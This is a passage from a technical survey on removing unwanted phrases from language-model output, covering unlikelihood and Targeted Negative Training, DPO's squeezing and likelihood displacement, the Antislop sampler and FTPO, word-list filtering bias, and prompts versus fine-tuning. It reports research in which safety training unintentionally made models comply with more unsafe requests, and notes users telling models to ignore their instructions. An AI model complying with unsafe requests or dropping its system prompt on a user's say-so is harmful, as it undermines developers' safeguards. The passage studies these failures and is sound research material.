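Token A takes nearly all of the freed probability. The acceptable tokens would keep their old proportions only if training raised their logits by equal amounts, but the unlikelihood loss raises each logit in proportion to the token's current probability, so A's lead grows with every step. After three steps B has a probability of 0.09, compared with the 0.17 it would have if the freed probability were shared proportionally.

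Penalties in reinforcement learning have a similar effect. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves that when a model divides most of its probability among a few tokens, a negative update on one of them moves the lost probability mainly to the others. A developer who penalises a stock phrase therefore raises the probability of the model's next most likely choice, which may be another stock phrase.

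These calculations move the logits directly. Real training moves the weights, which also affect the logits in other contexts.

### The smallest change that removes a token

The last column of the table has a precise justification. Zhang and colleagues define a minimal targeted update as the new distribution that gives no probability to the unwanted outputs and otherwise stays as close as possible to the old one. They measure closeness by

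KL(p‖p₀) = Σ p(x) × log(p(x)/p₀(x))

where p₀ is the old distribution and p the new one. With the two distributions in the opposite order, the divergence would be infinite, because the new distribution gives zero to something that the old one allowed.

To find the minimum, let Z be the total probability of the acceptable tokens (0.4 in the example) and let q be the old distribution with the unwanted token deleted and the rest divided by Z. For every acceptable token, p₀(x) = Z × q(x). Substituting this gives

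KL(p‖p₀) = KL(p‖q) − log Z

The second term doesn't depend on p. The first is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals q. So the unique answer is q, with probabilities 0, 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and a divergence of −log 0.4, or 0.92. Giving all the probability to token A would also remove the unwanted token, but with a larger divergence of −log 0.3, or 1.20.

Blocking a token in the sampling step produces exactly this distribution, as the table for "Once upon a" showed. Zhang and colleagues wanted to build the same result into the weights, so that the application no longer needs the block. Blocking the token during training does not achieve this. *Structural Automata* describes a method that removes rejected tokens from the softmax before computing the loss. The removed tokens receive no gradient, so the model never learns to avoid them and still needs the block afterward.

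Zhang and colleagues' method, Targeted Negative Training (TNT), starts with texts written by the original model, in which software or people have marked the unwanted tokens. At each position, the training program takes the original model's probabilities, sets any marked token to zero and rescales the rest so they sum to one. It then trains the new model to match this target. Where no token is marked, the target is the original distribution, to keep the new model close to the original. A developer can add bans in any order and get the same target, because removing two tokens gives the same probabilities whichever is removed first.

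TNT's target is the smallest change that avoids banned phrases only when each token is considered separately, not when whole answers are. Suppose half of a model's answers begin with a word that nearly always leads to a banned phrase. Removing the answers that contain the phrase and rescaling the probabilities of the rest would make that opening rare. TNT's target keeps the opening as common as before and changes the probabilities only later, at the banned phrase itself.

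### Targeted Negative Training in practice

Zhang and colleagues tested TNT on T5 base, a model with 220 million weights that was already small and old at the time. The model summarised news articles, where an automatic rule flagged hallucinations in about 21% of its summaries, and replied to online comments, where a classifier found toxic language in about 8% of its replies. They compared TNT with negative likelihood and unlikelihood, each combined with ordinary training on the unmarked tokens. Without that ordinary training, the model's output became gibberish within a few steps.

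The table compares the methods at settings that removed at least three quarters of the unwanted outputs. BLEU measures how closely the new texts match the original model's texts, and a score of 100 means they are identical. The last two columns count obvious faults. TNT has several versions. For summaries, the table shows the only one that Zhang and colleagues list at this level of reduction, and for replies, it shows the one with the lowest toxicity.

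| Task and method | Flagged outputs | BLEU | Repeated words | Stray "??" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: original model | 21.3% | 100 | 76 | 0 |
| Summaries: negative likelihood | 3.1% | 32.8 | 1,297 | 92 |
| Summaries: unlikelihood | 3.4% | 50.3 | 127 | 324 |
| Summaries: TNT | 3.7% | 49.2 | 99 | 67 |
| Replies: original model | 8.2% | 100 | 16 | 4 |
| Replies: negative likelihood | 1.8% | 13.6 | 287 | 136 |
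| Replies: unlikelihood | 1.7% | 37.1 | 23 | 1,122 |
| Replies: TNT | 1.0% | 60.2 | 21 | 3 |

Negative likelihood made the model repeat words more often. Zhang and colleagues write that repeated words became 17 times as frequent in one task and 38 times in the other, but their own counts give about 17 and 18. Unlikelihood caused far fewer repeats but scattered question marks through the text, a fault the training had neither encouraged nor penalized.

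TNT was clearly better on toxic replies. On summaries, it caused fewer faults than unlikelihood but stayed no closer to the original, unless the developer accepted a smaller reduction in hallucinations. Some versions of TNT could then stay much closer, whereas no setting of the older losses produced summaries with a BLEU score above 54. The results were similar on a one-billion-weight version of Google's PaLM 2, where TNT offered the better trade-off up to a 50% reduction. Going further was difficult with TNT, while the older losses could do so but caused many more obvious faults.

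Software marked the bad passages in both tasks, and the toxicity classifier was only moderately accurate, so the percentages are rough. TNT also rescales the probability of everything unmarked, so bad words missing from a phrase list can become more common. Zhang and colleagues address this by marking those words too and training again.

The principle has since been used in other kinds of training. For example, *KLOD* (2026), a method for correcting single facts in a model, raises the probability of the right token and keeps the proportions among all the other tokens close to what they were.

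### The squeezing effect

Negative likelihood distorts the probabilities of other tokens most when the unwanted token is already rare. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9, two harmless ones 0.05 and 0.03, and the unwanted one 0.02. The loss lowers the unwanted token's logit by 1 − 0.02, or 0.98, and raises every other token's logit by that token's own probability. The table compares one such step with a step of the same size using the unlikelihood loss.

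| Token | Before | After negative likelihood | After unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.900 | 0.961 | 0.902 |
| Harmless | 0.050 | 0.023 | 0.049 |
| Harmless | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.030 |
| Unwanted | 0.020 | 0.003 | 0.019 |

The two harmless tokens lost more than half of their probability, although their logits rose slightly. The most likely token's logit rose by 0.9, and because softmax divides by the sum over all tokens, this increase reduced the other tokens' shares. The unlikelihood loss hardly changed anything, since its gradient is proportional to a probability of only 0.02.

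Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls this the squeezing effect and analyses it in a simplified model where only the last layer changes. In this model, a negative-likelihood step always lowers the unwanted token's probability and raises that of the most likely other token. Among the remaining tokens, likely ones tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it. The effect tends to be stronger when one token already dominates or when the unwanted token is already improbable.

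As training makes a banned phrase less likely, each further step lowers the phrase's probability less and lowers the probability of harmless alternatives more. *RIFT* (2026) addresses this by replacing log p with p − 1 for bad examples. The two are almost equal when p is near 1, but as p approaches zero, the slope of log p grows without limit, while the slope of p − 1 stays constant.

Ren looked for squeezing in models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights, from the Pythia and Qwen families. After supervised fine-tuning, further training with DPO lowered the probability of nearly every kind of answer that Ren tracked, including random sentences that were not in the training data. The exception was an artificial sequence of the model's most likely token at each position, which became steadily more probable. A model in this state can get stuck in loops. In one of Ren's examples, the model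 repeatedly thanks the user and invites further requests.

### How DPO can make the preferred answer less likely

The DPO loss depends only on how much the log-probability of the preferred answer changes relative to that of the rejected answer, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose training lowers the preferred answer's log-probability from −20 to −25 and the rejected answer's from −22 to −35. The bracket in the formula rises from 0 to 8, and with β at 0.1 the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.37, even though the preferred answer is now about 150 times less likely than before. The lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair.

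Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They reproduced it in a very simple setting, training on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and the model is trained on one-token answers. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

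| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Some of the tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, and "No" with a space |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah, no |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, sure |

Displacement is harmless when the probability moves to another spelling of the same word. But when the two answers were similar in meaning, the probability often moved to an answer with the opposite meaning.

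The arithmetic of logits alone cannot explain these results. If training raises "No" and lowers "Never" equally at the same position, no other logit changes and "No" must become more likely. Squeezing cancels out in this case, according to Ren's calculation. In longer answers it stops cancelling out after the first word that differs, because the model is then predicting the next token from two different texts. Single-token answers have no later positions, so Razin and colleagues looked for the cause in the numbers the model uses to represent words.

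A model computes a token's logit by multiplying the token's list of numbers with the matching numbers in the model's internal state and adding up the products. Imagine lists of only two numbers, in which the first runs from denial to agreement: (−1, 0.2) for "No", (−1.5, 0) for "Never" and (1, 0.2) for "Yes". To favor "No" over "Never", training shifts the internal state along the difference between them, (0.5, 0.2). The logit of "No" changes by −0.46, "Never" by −0.75 and "Yes" by +0.54. "No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained on both, because a mild denial differs from a strong one partly by being closer to agreement. Real training also changes the tokens' own numbers, but Razin and colleagues' theorems describe the same mechanism.

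Their main experiment was meant to make two models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge preferred refusals to compliance. DPO instead lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts, from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers had been refusals, so training had mostly lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another, and probability shifted to answers that complied.

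To find the harmful pairs in advance, Razin and colleagues compute a score for each pair. They sum the model's internal states over each answer, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. The higher a pair's score, the more probability its preferred answer lost in training. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict this loss. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, corrected for answer length, raised the refusal rates. Adding ordinary training on the preferred answers also prevented the drop but raised refusals less.

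To remove a phrase, a developer might pair each answer with a copy that lacks the phrase. The two answers would be nearly identical. Edit distance predicted displacement poorly, so this similarity doesn't prove that the pairs would cause it, but the developer should track the probability of the preferred answers as well as the gap between that and the probability of the rejected ones.

### Remedies for squeezing and displacement

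Before DPO, Ren fine-tuned a model on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones, so that the rejected answers were no longer improbable when DPO started to push them down. Judge models initially rated this version slightly below the standard one. After four rounds of DPO, ChatGPT chose this version's answers in 69% of comparisons and Claude in 60%. The drawback for a developer who wants to suppress a phrase is that this method first teaches the model to write it.

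A second approach eases off once a rejected answer has become rare. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that also process images, traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already finds unlikely. DPO reduces the weight of such pairs, but often by too little. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, therefore multiply the rejected answer's term in the DPO formula by a gate:

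g = σ(α × [s − τ])

Here s is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the rejected answer's tokens. With the paper's settings, α = 50 and τ = 0.1, the gate is 0.99 when s is 0.2, 0.5 when s is 0.1, and 0.01 when s is 0.01. The push against a rejected answer therefore weakens as that answer becomes less likely. The smaller rejected term also keeps the loss from flattening early, so training continues to push the preferred answer up.

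Mouiche and Bahi compared this with other remedies on Pythia-410M. The table shows changes in log-probability from the start of preference training. A change of −11.90 means an answer became about 150,000 times less likely. IPO and Cal-DPO are variants of DPO that aim for a fixed target instead of an ever-larger gap.

| Method | Gap between the two answers | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers |
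|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Ren's preparation, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Standard DPO had nearly the largest gap of all the methods they tested, but it also did the most damage to unrelated answers, so someone who monitored only the gap would have chosen the wrong method. Ren's preparation did not stop the preferred answers from becoming less likely here. This is hard to reconcile with the favorable verdicts of Ren's judges, though likelihood and judged quality are different measures.

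How badly DPO squeezes depends on the model and the data. On the same dataset, LLaMA-7B's preferred answers lost only 0.06. The gate produced a gain in all eight combinations of model and dataset, but the evidence that it improves the writing is weaker. Judge models preferred the gated versions in 52% to 69% of comparisons, on only 30 prompts.

Gates can also protect tokens that are probably right. *PRISM* (2026) applies the −log(1 − p) penalty to risky-looking factual tokens in its training examples, to make the model less certain of them. It switches the penalty off wherever applying it would stop the token from being the model's first choice.

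### Why negative examples still help

Experiments suggest that training on bad examples as well as good ones is useful despite these side effects, especially when the bad examples come from the model itself.

Tajwar and colleagues compared the main types of training methods on artificial problems and two standard preference datasets. Methods that lowered the likelihood of bad answers, or that trained on answers newly sampled from the model, generally beat methods that only raised the likelihood of good answers from a fixed dataset. Each technique helped independently, and using both worked better still. They helped most when the original model rarely gave the best answers. If the model already gave good answers often, training on those alone could be enough.

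Squeezing may explain why the source of the examples matters. A model usually gives a fairly high probability to an answer it has just written, and pushing down a likely token harms the others less than pushing down a rare one. In Zhang and colleagues' toxicity task, every method changed the model's other behavior less when the marked texts were the model's own than when they came from an outside dataset.

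Self-generated examples don't remove the problem completely. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examined GRPO on mathematics problems, with eight answers to each. After a single update, some correct answers had barely gained probability or had lost some. The cause was often a wrong answer that was nearly right, or a right answer in the wrong format. GRPO penalises every token of a failed answer equally, so it also penalised the sound reasoning that these answers shared with the correct ones.

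Leaving out the negative examples, however, lowered average performance by 1.3%. Deng and colleagues got better results by keeping them and reducing the penalty on the tokens that most harmed correct answers. A reward that punishes a stock phrase creates an extreme version of this problem, because an answer with one bad phrase may be otherwise excellent. GRPO would penalise the whole answer, and only comparison with many other answers would gradually show which words caused the penalty.

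The role of negative examples also changes during training, which limits what one-step calculations can predict. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, measured at points during training whether the positive and negative parts of each update moved the model toward the answers it gave once fully trained. When training used only negative examples, the updates moved the model toward its final answers throughout, as the redistribution of probability would suggest. In DPO, the preferred answers accounted for most of this movement on prompts like those in the training data. On related prompts from another dataset, the negative part at first pushed the model away from its final answers and later became the part that led to them. In GRPO, the negative part mainly counteracted the positive part, which probably keeps the model from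 settling on one kind of answer too early. Wang and colleagues then varied the strength of the negative part during training and improved on the standard methods in preference training, reasoning and the use of software tools.

This training assumes that the examples marked as bad are bad. *Fast and Fluent Diffusion Language Models via Convolutional Decoding and Rejective Fine-tuning* (2025) warns that mislabeling good text as bad is particularly harmful when the model wrote the text. The model gives its own text a high probability, so the loss penalizes it heavily and the model unlearns something good. To avoid this, the researchers made their bad examples by inserting repeated patterns into good text according to a rule. A string match labels a banned phrase just as reliably, but it can't identify a false statement about a person, and if a true statement were mislabeled, the model would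 learn not to say it.

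## Can a long list of phrases be banned without spoiling the writing?

A list of a language model's stock phrases can run to thousands of entries. To suppress them all, a developer can block the tokens they start with, have software intercept each phrase as the model writes it, or train the model on records of those interceptions. Some of these methods damage the rest of the writing much more than others.

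### Blocking tokens

The crudest method lowers a token's logit so far, for example with a logit bias of −100, that the model never samples it. This works for a word that has its own token. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a model may have to write as "cat" followed by "atonic". Blocking "cat" also removes every other word whose first token is "cat". Blocking "atonic" spares those words but takes effect only after the model has written "cat", when few sensible continuations remain. Phrases are harder to ban because they usually start with common words. To ban "voice barely above a whisper" by its first token, a developer has to ban "voice" everywhere.

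*Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias* describes how the text game AI Dungeon once let players ban words from their stories this way. In its example, the prompt asks for the capital of France. The developers penalised " Paris" and " par", another token that can begin the word, and GPT-3 answered "France is a country". The logit bias setting accepted at most 300 tokens at the time.

In their Taboo experiment, Candussio and colleagues tried blocking every token that could begin a forbidden word or a related word. This sometimes blocked harmless words that shared a root with a forbidden one. In another version, they let the model finish each word, compared its stem with the forbidden stems, and went back only if it matched one. Paech and colleagues apply the same idea to whole phrases.

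### Finding the overused phrases

Paech and colleagues call overused phrases "slop" and find them by comparing a model with human writers. They had each model write 2,000 pieces from Reddit's creative writing prompts. They then computed a ratio for each word, and for each pair and triple of words that remained after they removed "the", "of" and the like:

ρ = frequency in the model's text / frequency in human text

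The name "Elara" was 85,513 times as frequent in the output of Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, as in human text. The triple "heart hammered ribs" was 1,192 times as frequent. Nearly all models share some habits, and "flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 66 of 67 models. But the lists differ between model families, so each model needs its own list.

Half of the 2,000 patterns on the list for Gemma are single words, a quarter are pairs and a quarter are triples. The human baseline for pairs and triples was fiction from Reddit and Project Gutenberg, but the baseline for single words was wordfreq, a library of word frequencies in general English. "Nodded", "muttered" and "grinned" rank among the most overused words for most of the 67 models, but novels also use them more than newspapers do. Some entries therefore probably reflect the genre more than the model's habits.

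### Backing up and trying again

The Antislop sampler is software that controls the sampling step. It lets the model write freely and checks the text for listed patterns after each token. When it finds a complete pattern, it deletes the text back to the pattern's first token, lowers that token's probability, and draws again:

new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

The ban strength s runs from 0 (no ban) to 1 (effectively a total ban). Before drawing a token, the sampler also discards any whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's.

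At intermediate strengths, a banned word can still appear where nothing else fits. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and after "The art of" the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and "Mural" 0.0005. Setting the strength, s, to 0.2 lowers "Tapestry" to 0.0099. "Mural" is still only about a twentieth as likely, so a filter that discards words less than a tenth as likely as the top word removes it, and "Tapestry" stays. The sampler then ignores this occurrence to avoid looping. In tests at a strength of 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of the listed patterns from ordinary stories but allowed them when the prompt explicitly asked for them.

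Going back to the start of the phrase matters because, if the software blocked only the last word of "voice barely above a whisper", the model would have to finish "voice barely above a" some other way. Targeted Negative Training has the same weakness. According to *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), to choose words as if the whole answer had to obey the rule, the software would have to weigh each token by the chance of completing an acceptable answer from there. The Antislop sampler doesn't compute that chance, but going back lets the model avoid starting the phrase.

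The sampler also accepts regular expressions, which describe a sentence pattern instead of exact words. Paech and colleagues used a set of these to remove every "It's not X, it's Y" construction they could detect in the output of Qwen3 4B.

Backing up slows generation. On one Nvidia H100 chip, the sampler generated 69% fewer tokens per second with a list of 1,000 patterns and 96% fewer with 8,000, so the same text took about 3 and 25 times as long. Paech and colleagues regard these as worst cases, because few applications need such long lists and the version they timed generated text in chunks before checking it. The sampler also needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

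### Training on one token per violation

To avoid the delay, Paech and colleagues use the sampler's records to train the ban into the model's weights. Suppose a story begins "Once upon a time, Princess" and the model continues with "Elara". The token that starts "Elara" becomes the rejected token, and plausible alternatives at the same position, such as "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde", become the chosen tokens. The training example ends there, so the rest of the story receives no penalty.

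Their method, final token preference optimisation (FTPO), minimises a loss with three parts:

L = L_pref + λ₁ × L_target + λ₂ × L_other

The first part makes the chosen tokens overtake the rejected one. If Δ is a chosen token's logit minus the rejected token's logit, the penalty for that chosen token is

log(1 + e^(m − Δ))

where m is a margin, 2 by default. L_pref averages these penalties with weights of (m − Δ)/m, limited to between 0 and 1. A chosen token that trails by 3 has a penalty of 5.0 and full weight. One that leads by 1 has a penalty of 1.3 and half weight, and one that leads by 2 drops out of the calculation. DPO has no such cutoff, so it can keep driving the two tokens apart.

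The other two parts limit how far the logits move from their values at the start of training. L_target averages the squared changes in the logits of the chosen and rejected tokens, after subtracting a small allowance so that they can move slightly without penalty. L_other does the same for the rest of the vocabulary, but with no allowance. Both parts measure changes in logits rather than probabilities because softmax redistributes probability across the whole vocabulary when any logit changes, and a penalty on probability changes would move the logits of unrelated words to compensate.

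If the logits of unrelated tokens stay fixed, their probabilities keep the same proportions to one another, as in the minimal update that Zhang and colleagues derived, but the chosen tokens gain more than their proportional share. In a test run with the default settings, the rejected token's logit fell by an average of 3.93, the chosen tokens' rose by 1.23, and the others fell by 0.26. The odds of a chosen token over the rejected one therefore rose about 170-fold.

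Removing either safeguard badly damaged the writing. Raising the margin to 16, which effectively disables the cutoff, brought suppression to 98%, but the writing score fell from 67.8 to 19.6 and the output degenerated into single repeated words. Removing L_target lowered the score to 39.7. Making L_target eight times as strong preserved the writing but reduced suppression to 56%.

### The four methods compared

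Paech and colleagues compared token blocking, the sampler, FTPO and DPO on Gemma 3 12B, with lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns. The model wrote 1,000 pieces with each method, from prompts not used in training. GPT-5 scored these for spelling, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality. Claude Sonnet 4 scored separate stories of about 30,000 tokens, where repetition is more obvious. Suppression is the percentage decrease in the frequency of listed patterns.

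| Version of Gemma 3 12B | Suppression | Writing quality | Long stories | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO, 4,000 patterns | 90% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 4,000 patterns | 81% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 |
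| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

The sampler at full strength removed every listed pattern and scored slightly above the original model on writing quality. Token blocking was already unusable with 2,000 patterns, and its quality score fell to 28 with 8,000.

FTPO therefore performed almost as well as the sampler without slowing generation. It had small side effects, such as a drop from 59.0% to 55.9% on a general knowledge test with the shortest list. There was no such drop with the longest list, so differences of a few points may be noise. FTPO also removed 89% of 1,000 patterns from Mistral Small 3.2 without lowering its writing score. Llama 3.3 70B became repetitive more easily, so the researchers trained only its output layer, which removed 66%.

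Language models assigned these scores using a rubric that mostly covers visible faults. Paech and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with human raters and testing other kinds of writing.

### What the result means for DPO

DPO lowered writing quality by 4.8 to 13.2 points in the table, although the text of *Antislop* gives the loss as 6 to 15. This result may not hold for DPO in general, because Paech and colleagues applied it to single tokens with one chosen alternative each, whereas developers normally use it on whole answers.

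They also stopped both methods when the model preferred the chosen token in 85% of training pairs. In a separate test with 1,000 patterns, DPO's writing quality dropped sharply once that figure passed 40%, while FTPO could approach 100% with little damage, so the shared stopping point favored FTPO. When the researchers raised β from 0.1 to 1.0, DPO lost less than 1% of its quality and still suppressed 75% of the patterns, compared with 94% for FTPO on the same data. The fairer conclusion is that DPO offers a worse trade-off on this task.

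The comparison also left out DPO's many variants. *TD-DPO* (2026) lists ten methods that refine DPO at the level of individual tokens, one of which limits how far the model's probabilities can drift. *TAB-PO* (2026) points out that standard DPO uses part of each update on tokens that don't matter. Single-token pairs avoid this problem, but not the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues found. A version of DPO that prevents displacement and has a cutoff might come much closer to FTPO's results, but nobody has run that comparison on these lists.

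### What replaces a banned phrase

The suppression score counts only listed patterns, so it does not measure new habits that replace old ones. Paech and colleagues' software can search for such replacements and add them to the list, but the published settings for the 2,000-pattern list allow no additions after the first round. The trained model's vocabulary stayed varied, and its most overused phrases resembled those of human authors more closely than any other tested model's did. This suggests that replacements did not cancel the benefit.

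Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, measured replacement directly for characters' names. They collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models, including a version of Gemma 3 27B trained with FTPO. Their measure is the probability that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a name:

Σ c(c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

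Here c is the number of characters with a given name, N is the number of named characters, and the sum runs over all names. The measure doesn't need a list of names, so it also detects new names that the model starts to overuse.

One set of prompts told each model not to use its own 20 most common names. Averaged over 19 models, the probability that two characters shared one of those names fell from 7.0% to 0.2%, while the probability that they shared some other name rose from about 0.3% to 1.4%. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this the balloon effect and conclude that lists merely displace repetition. But the total probability of a shared name fell by more than three quarters, which suggests that lists displace some repetition and still reduce it overall.

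The replacement names were often odd. "Hemlock" appeared 44 times in Gemma's stories. The FTPO-trained Gemma used "Fitzwilliam" 51 times when a prompt also banned the names it used most. The share of characters whose first names appear in civil registries fell from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German. Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named its characters, began naming them and became more repetitive, using "Zorvath" 78 times.

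Mozo Quesada and colleagues got better results by replacing the fixed list with a running count. The model writes the story with placeholders and proposes five sets of names, each with a probability. A program then rejects sets that contain names already common in the model's output. The probability of a shared name fell to 0.4%, and the share of real names stayed much closer to normal. Most of the improvement came from asking for several sets, which alone cut repetition by 89%. The method uses 3.3 times as many tokens.

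They predict that banning "shimmer" would likewise increase "glimmer", but did not test this. They also examined the opening words of sentences, where only the FTPO-trained Gemma reduced repetition. It halved the repetition in English but left the most common Spanish opening just as frequent, so an English list evidently does not reduce repetition in other languages.

Fixed lists also go out of date. *SlopBench* (2026) scores models on sixteen kinds of supposed AI mannerism. The typical model now uses six of them, including three of the best known, no more often than people do.

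### What lists miss and what they wrongly catch

The Antislop software matches only complete words, so the entry "cat" does not match "cation", but a plural or a different verb ending needs its own entry. A model can also get past an exact match with a changed spelling or a paraphrase. Candussio and colleagues found that matching stems catches more forms but also blocks more harmless words.

Removing an exact match can still be a mistake if the phrase is bad only in some uses. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) examined "rather than" in research papers on language processing. Readers found almost none of the uses from 2019 annoying, but about half of the 2026 papers contained one that annoyed a given reader. The annoying uses more often rejected a position that nobody held. A ban on "rather than" would remove ordinary comparisons as well as the annoying uses.

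The consequences are more serious when a list is meant to remove offensive language. The best-documented cases are filters for pretraining data. The filter for *C4*, a large collection of web text, removed every document containing any word from a list originally made for a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that only 31% of the excluded documents were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. In small samples of excluded documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

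The list also removed some varieties of English far more than others. According to a statistical model of dialect, it excluded 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested two word lists on sentences that mention well-known people and found a smaller imbalance. One list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. The other list's most frequent matches included the harmless string "married to".

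Banning a phrase from a model's output does less damage per match than filtering out the whole document, but both can remove acceptable text because they match words regardless of meaning. Paech and colleagues warn that their method could suppress legitimate dialects and minority styles. Their pipeline automatically bans some words and phrases that never occur in its human texts, so an expression from a community missing from those texts could look like slop. They recommend that a person review every list before use, and their software lets developers exempt words.

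Context does not always settle what a word means, either. Members of some communities use slurs once aimed at them to express pride or friendship. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 members of the affected communities to judge 300 posts containing one of three such slurs. Their agreement with each other ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, depending on the slur, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

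Replacing the list with a language model does not solve this problem. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight systems, including GPT-4o and four built for moderation, on the same posts. None reliably matched the community's judgments, and all did worst on the slur reclaimed in Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and abusive use to the prompt changed the systems' explanations more than their decisions. Part of this failure is unavoidable because the annotators often disagreed with each other, and no system can match all of them.

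## For the same goal, does a prompt or fine-tuning work better?

Few researchers have tested a prompt and fine-tuning on the same task. In those tests, a good prompt has usually matched or beaten fine-tuning on models that follow instructions well. Fine-tuning has an advantage when users tell the model to ignore its instructions, or when the developer can train the model for a long time. Several of the best results come from using both.

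### The Pink Elephant study

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, studied how to make a chatbot avoid one subject, which they called the Pink Elephant, and discuss another, the Grey Elephant, instead. In their example, a chatbot for students applying to British universities must not bring up American ones. Training a separate model for each forbidden subject would have cost too much, so they wanted one model that would avoid whatever subject the system prompt named.

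They first had GPT-4 list about 2,500 pairs of alternatives, such as Nike and Adidas. A second model, StableBeluga2-70B, planned and wrote conversations that move from one alternative to the other, so that the chatbot's last reply mentions the forbidden alternative. The same model then criticised that reply and rewrote it without the mention. Software discarded conversations in which the chatbot mentioned the forbidden alternative too early, never mentioned it, or still mentioned it after the rewrite. The dataset contains 162,000 conversations.

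Castricato and colleagues call their training method direct principle feedback. It is DPO with the rewritten reply as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. Nobody has to rank the answers, because the rewrite was made to follow the rule. The researchers trained OpenHermes-7B and OpenHermes-13B, both based on Llama 2, with a fairly high β of 0.5 to preserve the models' other behavior.

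For the test, each model wrote a new last reply for conversations about pairs that were not in the training data. GPT-4 judged whether the reply mentioned the forbidden subject, directly or indirectly. On a sample of 200 replies, GPT-4 agreed with one human annotator 98.5% of the time and with a second 94.5% of the time. The table shows how often each model mentioned the subject.

| Model | No ban in the prompt | Ban in the prompt |
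|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-7B after training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes-13B after training | 34% | 15% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

Training taught the models to obey a ban in the prompt, even on subjects that were not in the training data. Without a ban, the trained models mentioned the subject as often as before. For the OpenHermes models, neither the prompt nor the training alone reduced mentions, but together they cut mentions by about half.

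The rise from 33% to 36% in the untrained 7B model is weak evidence that a ban can backfire, because it is just over twice the reported uncertainty and the 13B model shows no rise. The remaining 13% to 17% may overstate the failures, because some users in the test asked directly about the forbidden subject, and a polite refusal such as "I am not an expert in photography" still mentions it.

Training did little harm to other abilities. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, the 7B model's score rose from 5.19 to 5.28 and the 13B model's fell from 6.28 to 6.09. Both improved slightly on the average of four standard tests. Castricato and colleagues tested banning only one subject at a time.

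Even in 2024, GPT-4 did slightly better with a prompt alone than either trained model. Makers of newer models train them to follow system prompts, so developers now get much of this benefit without doing the training themselves. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used real system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store and HuggingChat, a similar service, to build more realistic training data. Fine-tuning on this data made models follow their system prompts considerably better, but still not reliably.

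### Making a model appear to forget

*Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and Smith, 2024) comes closer to comparing a prompt with a model trained to avoid one fixed subject, a comparison the Pink Elephant study did not make. The paper is about unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular training data from a finished model, for instance when a person has asked a company to delete their information.

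Their first test used the *Harry Potter* books. Other researchers had already fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to lose its knowledge of the series. Thaker and colleagues instead told unmodified models to answer as if they had never known the books. GPT-4 then rated the answers to 300 questions for familiarity with the series, on a scale from 0 to 5.

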